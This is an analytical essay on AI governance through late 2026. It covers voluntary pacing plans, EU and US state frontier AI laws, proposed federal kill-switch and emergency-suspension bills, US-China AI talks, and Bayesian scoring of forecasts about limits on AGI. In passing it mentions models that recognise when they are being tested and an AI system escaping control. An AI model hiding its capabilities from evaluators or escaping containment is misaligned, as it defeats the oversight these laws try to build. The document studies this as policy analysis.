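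David Sacks, who opposes a slowdown, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, people would know their talk of a slowdown had been a bid for favourable regulation or an election stunt. This is a fair challenge to the first step of Anthropic's plan, which Anthropic could take without permission and then did. It is less fair to the rest of the plan, because a lab that slows down alone may just fall behind its competitors.

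In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks Anthropic is winning the race and doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The leading company has the most to gain from a rule that preserves the current ranking. But this can't explain why Altman and Musk agreed, since the rule would keep their companies behind Anthropic. They may have been worried about the technology, or about Congress, where some members wanted much harsher measures.

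The plan is also limited, as Amodei says himself, because American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Beyond that point, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He thinks that "even an extra year or two" would allow researchers to reduce the risk greatly. If the lead is six months, coordination among democracies can gain at most half of an extra year, and the rest depends on Beijing's cooperation, which is the hardest part of the plan to secure.

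Amodei has since moved towards compulsory rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require audits and embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The limits claim concerns building AGI at all, and on that point Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, still agrees with the pessimists' forecast, though he would not call that outcome a failure.

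## Whether voluntary agreements lead to binding limits

Amodei's shift from promises to a proposed law follows a path that some defenders of soft cooperation expect governments to take. Their argument has four premises:

1. Soft cooperation gives governments shared facts and habits of working together.
2. The wording of soft agreements becomes the wording of law.
3. Those laws begin with disclosure and tighten into limits.
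4. All of this happens before anyone builds AGI.

Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four only a 24% chance. Limits could still come about in another way, such as after a disaster that frightens governments, so a flaw in this argument would not prove the limits claim.

### Shared facts and habits

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) prefer loose networks of governments, companies and experts to a central regulator. They argue that AI changes too fast for any one body to follow, and that overlapping efforts provide a backup when one fails. Their model is the internet, whose technical standards come from a loose collection of organisations with little government involvement. Some of this cooperation already exists in AI, where safety institutes test models together and Bengio's report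 gives governments a common summary of the evidence.

But internet standards mostly solve a coordination game, since an operator that ignores them cuts itself off from the network. A promise to hold back AI development is harder to keep. Kerry and colleagues themselves expect few opportunities for deep cooperation between the US and China in bodies such as the UN.

The London think tank Chatham House doubts that governments can agree even on the facts, because companies control most tests of their models and countries increasingly disagree about what counts as credible evidence. That seems too pessimistic about specialists, since they have produced two editions of Bengio's report with advisers from rival states. But it may be right about the politicians who would have to sign a treaty.

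### From promises to law

There is much better evidence that soft agreements turn into law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine American, European and voluntary texts, including the Seoul commitments, and finds four duties in all of them. Developers must write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess their models' risks and reduce those risks. Three of the laws that now apply to frontier developers, or soon will, compare with Seoul as follows:

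| | Whom it covers | Start | Main duties | Largest penalty | Does it forbid building a system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | May 2024 | Publish a framework and keep risks below set thresholds | None | Yes, above thresholds each company sets itself |
| EU AI Act | Models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, or that the EU designates | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, but the EU can take a model off its market |
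| California's SB 53 | Models over 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | January 2027 | As in California, but with 72 hours to report and a disclosure statement to file | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Only if the developer has not filed its statement |

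The EU's code of practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, comes closest to the Seoul promise. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the code "a voluntary tool" for meeting the AI Act's duties. Companies that sign it set criteria for acceptable risk and decide "whether or not to proceed with the development" of a model, according to the code's text on the same site. Each company still chooses its own criteria, as at Seoul, but a regulator with real powers now oversees the process.

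The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this as a power to compel and describes withdrawal as the most extreme measure. The EU could therefore keep a dangerous model away from European customers, but it would have little power over a company that trained an AGI in California and used it only there.

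The two American laws mainly require disclosure. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes how New York's governor rewrote her state's bill to match California's. In both states, a large developer that violates its own published framework breaks the law, whereas a company that ignored its Seoul promises risked little more than a bad grade. New York also requires companies to regularly summarize the risks from models they use in-house, which a law about products could miss.

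New York's legislators acknowledged that the idea came from developers' voluntary practice. In the final text published by the New York State Senate, they note that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice. They conclude that disclosure must become mandatory because not every developer provides enough information.

But legislators mostly copied promises the leading companies were already keeping, and left out the promise that could have stopped a company. As first passed, RAISE would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and cut the largest fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The remaining rule is that no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure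 statement. The statement lists details such as owners, addresses and contacts, and the extra fine for not filing one is $1,000 a day, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

It is also unclear how much the summits contributed to these laws. CSIS thinks the laws resemble one another because the same people worked on them. Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then helped lead the drafting of the EU code. The same few companies also lobbied in each jurisdiction. Since Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks before Seoul, American legislators might have written much the same laws without any summits.

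The penalties suit duties that require little of companies. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the EU's largest fine would be $600 million, while a first violation in New York would cost at most $1 million, or 0.005% of revenue. The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations also excludes many capable models. As of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above it and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, using public estimates. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were below the threshold.

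Making promises enforceable can also discourage companies from promising much. A developer in New York can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. After the November 2026 elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check them against their duties under state law. Competition is probably the main reason four leading developers had weakened their pledges to pause by June 2026, but a company that expects to be penalized for breaking a pledge has another reason to keep it vague.

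### A binding treaty that leaves AGI alone

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Kerry and colleagues rightly call the convention binding, though it binds only states that ratify it. It takes effect only after five states have ratified it, including three members of the Council.

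The convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for instance by giving people a way to challenge decisions that harm them. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and lets each state choose how to deal with other companies. It exempts national security and most research and development. Parties must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but each judges this for itself.

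The convention scores high on Abbott and Keohane's measure of obligation and low on their measures of precision and delegation. It does not restrain frontier development, because a country could keep every promise in it and still build AGI at full speed. It therefore should not count as a case of voluntary agreements leading to binding limits.

### The law in December 2026

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It left the duties on the most capable models in place. The delay matters to the AGI forecast mainly as a sign of how easily governments can loosen binding rules before applying them.

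In the United States, the state laws may not survive. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the next attempt, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan to override state laws on AI development for three years. The legal research group LawAI opposed the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an "excellent first step".

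The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would go much further towards restraint. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The combined 135 days is less than the six months suggested earlier as a minimum worth counting, but the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding of danger. In return, states could no longer impose their own rules on frontier transparency, audits or incident reports, so SB 53 and RAISE would largely lose their force.

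This would be a binding limit on training as well as release within one country, but it would apply only in an emergency. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that everything in the bill "with actual teeth" depends on catastrophic risk, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. A developer could build ever more capable systems as long as nobody found an imminent danger, and such danger is harder to find in models that recognise when they are being tested.

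The bill was not law by early December. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the fight over state laws was unresolved at the end of November, and that the privacy group EPIC had contested every federal attempt to override them since the previous December.

### From disclosure to limits

American state legislation moved away from limits between 2024 and early 2026. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but none of the later state bills that CSIS examined includes this requirement. In 2025 California's legislators added mandatory outside audits to SB 53, then removed them. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", in which other states quickly copied the final, milder version of SB 53. Illinois has approved a law that requires audits, but this is a partial exception because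 audits could make a later limit easier to enforce without imposing one themselves.

Two older cases show that a general agreement can lead to firm limits, and that firm limits can still fail. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which required them to cooperate on ozone research but did not limit any chemical. Thirty months later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, called CFCs. They later agreed to phase them out completely, and nearly every country joined.

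Climate diplomacy began in a similar way. The 1992 climate convention "merely encouraged" countries to stabilise their emissions, according to *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum* (Crossen, 2003). The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding cuts for developed countries, but the United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and China had no target. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

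Both conventions led to binding limits, but they differed in whether the limits held and covered enough of the problem. The biggest difference between the cases was probably cost. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's 2007 article "Of Montreal and Kyoto" compares estimates of each protocol's costs and benefits for the United States. The ozone protocol would cost about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, it would have gained about $1.4 trillion. Kyoto would have cost it about $325 billion and brought benefits of about $12 billion.

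The ozone negotiators also had an easier industry to deal with, because a few companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes. Montreal restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement, which gave them a reason to join, and a later fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Kyoto had no comparable trade penalty. A country that missed its target was supposed to make larger cuts in the next period, but it could withdraw instead.

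AI resembles the ozone case in that a few companies build the leading models. These companies depend on advanced chips from a small number of suppliers, so members of an agreement could deny chips to countries that stayed out. The financial incentives look more like those in the climate case, or worse, because the companies expect enormous profits and a narrower kind of AI might not be an adequate substitute for AGI.

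Beliefs about danger could change that comparison. In Grace's model, a player that thinks disaster is nearly certain gains by stopping even if no one else does, much as the United States would have gained by giving up CFCs on its own. Whether disclosure laws lead to binding limits may therefore depend more on what evidence of danger the disclosures reveal than on how well officials draft the laws.

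### Whether there is time

The two environmental cases also give a rough idea of speed. If governments had moved from the Bletchley Declaration to limits as fast as they did in each case, the dates would have been:

| | At the pace of ozone | At the pace of climate |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree on limits | Spring 2026 | June 2029 |
| The limits take effect | August 2027 | August 2036 |

Governments have already missed the first of these dates. The median forecast in MIRI's late 2023 poll put AGI at about 2032, so binding limits would have arrived in time at the pace of ozone diplomacy, but not at the pace of climate diplomacy. Counting from Bletchley is generous, because the Vienna and climate conventions were treaties whose members met regularly, and frontier AI has no comparable treaty.

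Defenders of the gradual route can answer that governments sometimes act much faster than treaty negotiators. For example, the US government took Fable 5 off the market three days after its release. But it acted alone, against a US company, while rival governments would have to negotiate a joint limit.

### Do soft agreements replace binding ones?

The rival hypothesis is that voluntary agreements take the place of law. Ministers can announce an accord and tell voters they have acted, and companies can argue that regulation would duplicate what they already do. Negotiators may also spend their limited time on non-binding texts.

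Britain, which hosted the first summit, is probably the best example. Chatham House notes that the government elected in 2024 promised AI regulation, then concentrated on attracting American investment. But Britain might have legislated even less without the summit, and its wish for investment could alone explain the lack of a law. The voluntary US accord of September 2026 also fits the hypothesis, since the president signed it while bills with penalties were pending in Congress.

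In New York, by contrast, legislators used the companies' frameworks to argue for a law. In 2026, state politicians from California, New York and Illinois also asked the leading labs to negotiate a pacing agreement with outside verification. In their letter, which Sen. Scott Wiener's office published, they said the agreement would not replace action by states, Congress or other countries. They wanted it because companies could act while governments caught up.

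A disclosure law may also substitute for a stricter one. A legislature that has passed a disclosure law can say it has dealt with frontier AI, which makes a stricter bill harder to pass. If Congress overrode the state laws but dropped the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, the United States could end up with one national disclosure law that no state could strengthen. That law would be binding, but it would have no bearing on the limits claim.

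### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House thinks a durable system may emerge only in response to a crisis, "when the political costs of inaction clearly exceed the costs of coordination". It sees no reason for the United States to constrain its own industry through a treaty when the country could regulate at home, and it thinks China cannot accept outside inspection of its models. International institutions mostly cannot enforce rules on either country. Regulators also have far fewer resources than the labs. Britain gave its safety institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major private labs spend in a week.

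Events in the summer of 2026 lend this some support. In July, days after OpenAI disclosed the incident involving Hugging Face, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August another member wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act because of the same incident.

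The ozone case also fits. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica two months after governments signed the Vienna Convention, but they had not yet proved its cause when the Montreal talks ended.

A crisis may not lead to binding limits. Soares gives the example of the pandemic, which led to no worldwide ban on gain-of-function research. A crisis can also lead governments to want the dangerous technology for themselves, as Yudkowsky expected. With AGI, the first crisis large enough to change governments' minds might be one that nobody can recover from.

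Earlier work can still be useful even if the crisis argument is right. Legislators in a hurry tend to use existing text, and the FRONTIER Act shares SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and much of its definition of catastrophic risk. If a disaster briefly makes strict limits politically possible, governments that already have definitions, trained testers and a draft treaty are more likely to impose them. Soft cooperation could then matter a great deal, even if it never led to limits by itself.

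### Evidence that would separate the hypotheses

The three accounts predict different things about timing and about which countries act:

| What to look at | If soft agreements lead to limits | If they replace limits | If limits need a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The months after a new voluntary accord | Stricter bills advance | Bills stall, and opponents cite the accord | Little changes |
| The months after a serious AI accident | Existing plans speed up somewhat | Companies make new promises and governments accept them | Governments adopt binding limits |
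| Countries most active in soft cooperation | They legislate first | They legislate late or weakly | No clear pattern |

The evidence so far is mixed. Legislators proposed limits within days of the July 2026 accident but had enacted none by early December. By then, companies had offered pacing plans and signed the White House accord. Voluntary agreements seem to be replacing binding limits more than leading to them, although four or five months is a short time for Congress to pass a law, and the accident may have been too small to count as a crisis.

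Records of how politicians reach their decisions would help more than dates alone, because accidents and voluntary accords often come close together. If members of Congress who vote against the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers cite the September accord as their reason, that would be direct evidence that the accord replaced binding limits. If Congress passes those powers in 2027 after a quiet year, using definitions from the state laws, the gradual route will have produced its first American limit. If Congress passes them only after a much worse accident, Chatham House's explanation will be the better one.

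## The talks between the United States and China in 2026

Even a strict American law would not restrict Chinese developers, and the claim about limits concerns what the leading states do together. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September and November 2026. Their governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. By the American account, the two presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. They did not agree to slow AI down, and the Trump administration openly opposes doing so.

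### Why these two states matter most

The United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models, with China slightly behind, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Trump said in November that "there really is no third place". A limit that both countries accepted would cover nearly every developer with a realistic chance of building AGI first. If either country refused, its companies could keep working towards AGI, and the other would have a strong reason to refuse too.

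About 60 governments and regional bodies signed the Paris summit's statement in 2025, including China but not the United States. If the statement had been a treaty banning training runs above a certain size, most of the signatories would have given up nothing, because no company on their territory was planning such a run. China would have given up a great deal while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google carried on, so it would probably not have signed. China might have changed its position if the United States had signed too, but another hundred signatures from other countries would have made little difference.

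A few smaller states have some power over the leading ones. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. In principle, they could deprive AI projects in the United States and China of chips. But the leading states would not have agreed to this limit, and Taiwan in particular can hardly risk defying Washington.

### From Geneva to New York

Envoys from the two countries first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under a dialogue agreed on by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, as Keaten (2024) reported in *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence*. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed for two years. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*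 that the Geneva meeting stalled, and they want each side to send technical experts along with senior officials next time.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They set no format or date. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. China called the accusation groundless.

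Twelve days later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the two countries had established an AI dialogue and might meet again in two months. The United States had also proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, though he did not explain how this would work. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first dialogue on AI. It was the first under Trump, though the countries had held such talks before.

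### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The AI passages are nearly identical, with two differences:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
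| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new word for AI in general, so the dialogue is no more about AGI than the Chinese name suggests. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the new term. *China, US agree on $30 billion tariff reduction and AI dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said only that Beijing "valued" Washington's use of it. The Chinese text kept the old term.

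Neither text defines an incident. An American official could argue that the July attack on Hugging Face did not threaten national security and so fell outside Bessent's original proposal. The September wording drops the national security condition and does not replace it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

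It is uncertain whether the exchange due in November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI that month, but neither Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) nor Bessent's reported remarks after the trip mention a round of the dialogue. Officials could have met without publicity, so these omissions are weak evidence that they missed the date.

### Shenzhen

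The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

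The Chinese account, from Xinhua, gives Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions. Xi's phrase is broader than Bessent's and much vaguer. Taken literally, it would rule out building an AGI that nobody could control, whether or not an army used it. But Xi had used almost the same words in Washington in September, and he attached no rule to them on either occasion.

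Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* that the governments released no joint text on AI, although the American, Chinese and Russian leaders issued a joint statement on nuclear risks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding on military AI would work.

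The understanding may be what Keohane called harmony. Neither president is likely to want software that can start a war without his approval, so each might have kept this rule without an agreement. The rule would become harder to keep if one military found that it could react much faster by removing humans from the decision. Each side would then need to know what the other's systems were doing, which is hard to check from outside.

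### Washington's opposition to slowing down

On the morning of his September meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Two days earlier he had told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. After the summit his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

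After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". This may be a real shift, since in September he had wanted no guardrail except his own prosecutors. But at the meeting he had warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

China has not offered to slow down either. According to Lim and Kok, it has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. When Dario Amodei urged slower development in September, Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Both reactions make sense in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but less sense if a government believes AGI would probably destroy the winner as well.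 They therefore suggest that neither government believed this.

### A first step or crisis management

Analysts mostly agree that the governments have promised little, but disagree about what those promises could lead to. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the incident channel could become the first mechanism between the two countries specifically for AI crises. He sees its advantage as not requiring the two countries to trust each other, only to admit that both are vulnerable. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, called the New York meeting a success because both sides had committed to keep talking, and he expects substance only once trust has grown.

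Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, also thinks the channel could build confidence. But he expects that "little will change" in the competition, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult.

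These readings are compatible, because a channel can improve crisis management without slowing the race. The disagreement that matters for AGI is about what the talks should cover. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation, and would exclude chip export controls and open models. That narrow scope would probably make the talks easier to sustain, but it would also leave the two sides with nothing to trade, and a government that gives up a chance at AGI will want something in return.

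In Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby says Washington should consider loosening its chip controls in exchange for a safety pact. Xi wanted looser controls, so the bargain is at least plausible. But more chips would help Chinese developers build AGI sooner if the pact failed, so Washington would want to be able to check compliance before allowing the sales. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department instead tightened the controls, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

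### Reporting an accident and not running the risk

The incident channel provides for reporting accidents but allows the dangerous activity to continue. An agreement to avoid the risk would stop some of that activity. If an American lab lost control of a system, Washington might have to notify Beijing, but nothing in the agreement would have prohibited the lab from building it.

The Cold War "red telephone", to which people have compared the channel, shows that such agreements may restrain little but can precede ones that restrain more. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in 1963, and in September 1971 they promised to notify each other of certain accidents with nuclear weapons. Neither agreement limited any weapon, but eight months after the second, the same negotiations produced the first SALT agreement, which set shallow limits.

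Accident reports could make a later limit on AI easier to reach by changing what each government believes about the danger and showing each that the other has received the same bad news. If frightening reports moved both governments into the middle range of Grace's model, a mutual halt could become possible. The channel would also require officials to agree on whom to call and what counts as a serious incident, and anyone drafting a limit would need similar definitions.

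Reports can also build trust in a way that declarations cannot, because admitting a failure is embarrassing. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is equally likely to be open or secretive about accidents, and that an open government would report 80% of serious incidents and a secretive one 20%. If American intelligence detects a serious incident in China and Beijing then reports it unprompted, Washington should become 80% confident that Beijing is open. A second such report would raise this to 94%. If Beijing had hidden the first incident, Washington's confidence should have fallen to 20%.

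These numbers are invented, and the method works only for incidents that Washington can detect independently. If it hears nothing, it cannot tell whether China had no incidents or concealed them. Honesty about accidents is also weak evidence that a government would keep a promise not to build AGI, because the temptation to break that promise would be far greater than the temptation to hide an accident. A limit on AGI would therefore need inspections, which an incident channel doesn't provide. Washington and Beijing have started with alerts, which Amodei put last when he spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He proposed starting with narrow bans, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons, then building systems to verify them, and only then creating a global alert system.

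The channel may not work even for accidents. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Most AI accidents will happen inside companies, which are not part of the arrangement, so a government can pass on only what its companies tell it. Reporting that an AI system has escaped would also reveal to a rival what that system can do, which is a reason to keep quiet.

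### The four-part test

| | Adjustment to others | Frontier development as the object | Depth | Something that holds parties to the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Slight: each attends because the other does | Partly: its risks, not its pace | None | Only the next meeting |
| Incident channel | Planned: each would report so that the other does | No: it starts after something has gone wrong | Slight: a government might share what it would have hidden | The threat to stop reporting |
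| Military understanding | Unclear | No: it covers what armies do with AI | Unknown, probably slight | Nothing public |

None of the three counts as coordination to restrain AGI. Bessent said that the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition", and that American labs need to keep their lead. The incident channel comes closest to cooperation in Keohane's sense, because each side would give up some secrecy if the other did the same, but it would not delay any training runs.

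### What the talks do to the pessimists' claims

The talks make the attention claim harder to defend, because the leaders of both AI powers discussed AI at three meetings in seven months, and Xi repeatedly raised human control of it. Trump's talk of a conspiracy shows that a leader can pay attention to the subject and still react with disbelief.

The racing claim has some support, mostly from Bessent, who called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. This is close to the reasoning Yudkowsky expected. But Bessent feared China's AI rather than AI that escapes everyone's control, and Trump, who dismisses that second fear, can hardly be racing because of it. The chip controls are also ambiguous. They slow China's AI development and may delay AGI there, but Washington imposed them to protect its lead, and China did not agree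 to them.

The American statements are better evidence than the meetings of whether the talks will lead to limits on AGI. Governments have to talk before they can agree on a limit, but they also talk when they only want to avoid an accidental war. By saying that dialogue must not lead to governance, the American administration has told China roughly where the talks will stop, though that policy could change. Xiao Qian, writing for Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, sees the two countries beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety, and points out that the heads of leading labs on both sides now talk openly about preparing for AGI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could begin to define "joint guardrails".

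The talks cannot test the containment claim because the two countries have not agreed on a limit that outsiders could escape, but they do suggest how outsiders would get around one. Chinese companies release many of their models for anyone to download, and no government can recall a model once it has been downloaded. China also launched its World AI Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, and presented it to the developing world as a way to share the technology. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". If the United States and China agreed on a limit, they would have to persuade countries like Pakistan that it was not meant to keep them behind.

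## How to score the forecast

In November 2023, soon after the Bletchley summit, Oliver Habryka and Nate Soares, who both feared AGI, discussed whether governments had given them any reason for hope. Habryka runs LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. Soares, of MIRI, had argued the year before that warning shots would not change much. They agreed on most of the facts, but Habryka was much more hopeful (*How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, Habryka and Soares, 2023).

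Habryka did not think governments had done anything concrete yet, and he did not expect any AI lab to scale up more slowly over the next year. But society slows down many industries with rules and paperwork, and he thought it might do the same to AI without first understanding the danger. He now saw about ten extra years. Soares thought regulators take decades, and sometimes need a disaster or two, to go from requiring paperwork to effectively banning something. He said the odds of a good outcome had improved by "a factor of two, from ~0% to ~0%", because governments were giving the problem more lip service than he had predicted.

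They disagreed mainly about how close the world was to stopping. Habryka thought that not building AGI isn't that hard and that people might be close to stopping, so a few shocks could be enough. Soares replied that shocks only help when things are already nearly right. He argued that COVID-19 didn't lead to good pandemic policy because the world had been nowhere near it beforehand.

Soares compared the new AI bodies to the Uranium Committee, the slow-moving group that the American government set up in 1939, before the Manhattan Project. He said such committees sometimes become effective and sometimes just go on wasting time. The Manhattan Project built the bomb, so if governments' interest in AI grew in the same way, it would be evidence for the racing claim rather than for restraint.

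Others thought the pessimists should revise their views more. In a forum discussion from about the same time, a commenter who worked at OpenAI wrote that "doomers" had been far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT, and that the commenter and others had said so beforehand. The commenter wanted them to trust their whole approach less, including their private models of how the world works and their high estimates of doom. One reader answered that it "remains to be seen what the right level of pessimism was", since governments might still make things much worse. But this reader admitted having been generally pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, and resolved to rely less on Yudkowsky's rhetoric when no clearly stated model supported it.

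The two commenters were partly arguing about different claims. Governments' sudden interest in 2023 is mostly evidence about the attention claim, while how pessimistic to be also depends on what governments do later.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The arithmetic behind Soares's "~0% to ~0%" is sound. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The odds after new evidence are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

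If Soares had started at 0.1%, doubling the odds would have raised his estimate to about 0.2%. The same evidence would have moved someone who started at 30% to about 46%. Soares would sound unmoved and the other person excited, even if they agreed completely about what the summits meant.

Soares also measures disagreement in bits, where each bit is a factor of two in the odds. Habryka gave a 30% chance that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would all press a button that made humanity stop trying to build AGI directly and work on enhancing human intelligence first. Soares said he was "a few bits lower". If "a few" means three, his estimate was about 5%. Nobody can score either forecast, because no such button exists.

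### The attention claim

The probabilities in the following examples are invented. Suppose that in 2022 an observer gave a 50% chance to the claim that governments would not take extreme AI risk seriously until too late. The observer thought that summits like those at Bletchley and Seoul were 10% likely if the claim was true and 70% likely if it was false, a likelihood ratio of one seventh. Once the summits took place, the observer's odds on the claim would fall from even to 1 to 7, which is a probability of 12.5%.

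Other reasonable people could start from different numbers:

| Observer | Confidence before | Chance of the summits if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50% | 10% | 70% | 12.5% |
| A more convinced pessimist | 80% | 10% | 70% | 36% |
| Someone who expects empty summits anyway | 50% | 50% | 70% | 42% |
| Someone who thought summits unlikely in any case | 50% | 10% | 20% | 33% |

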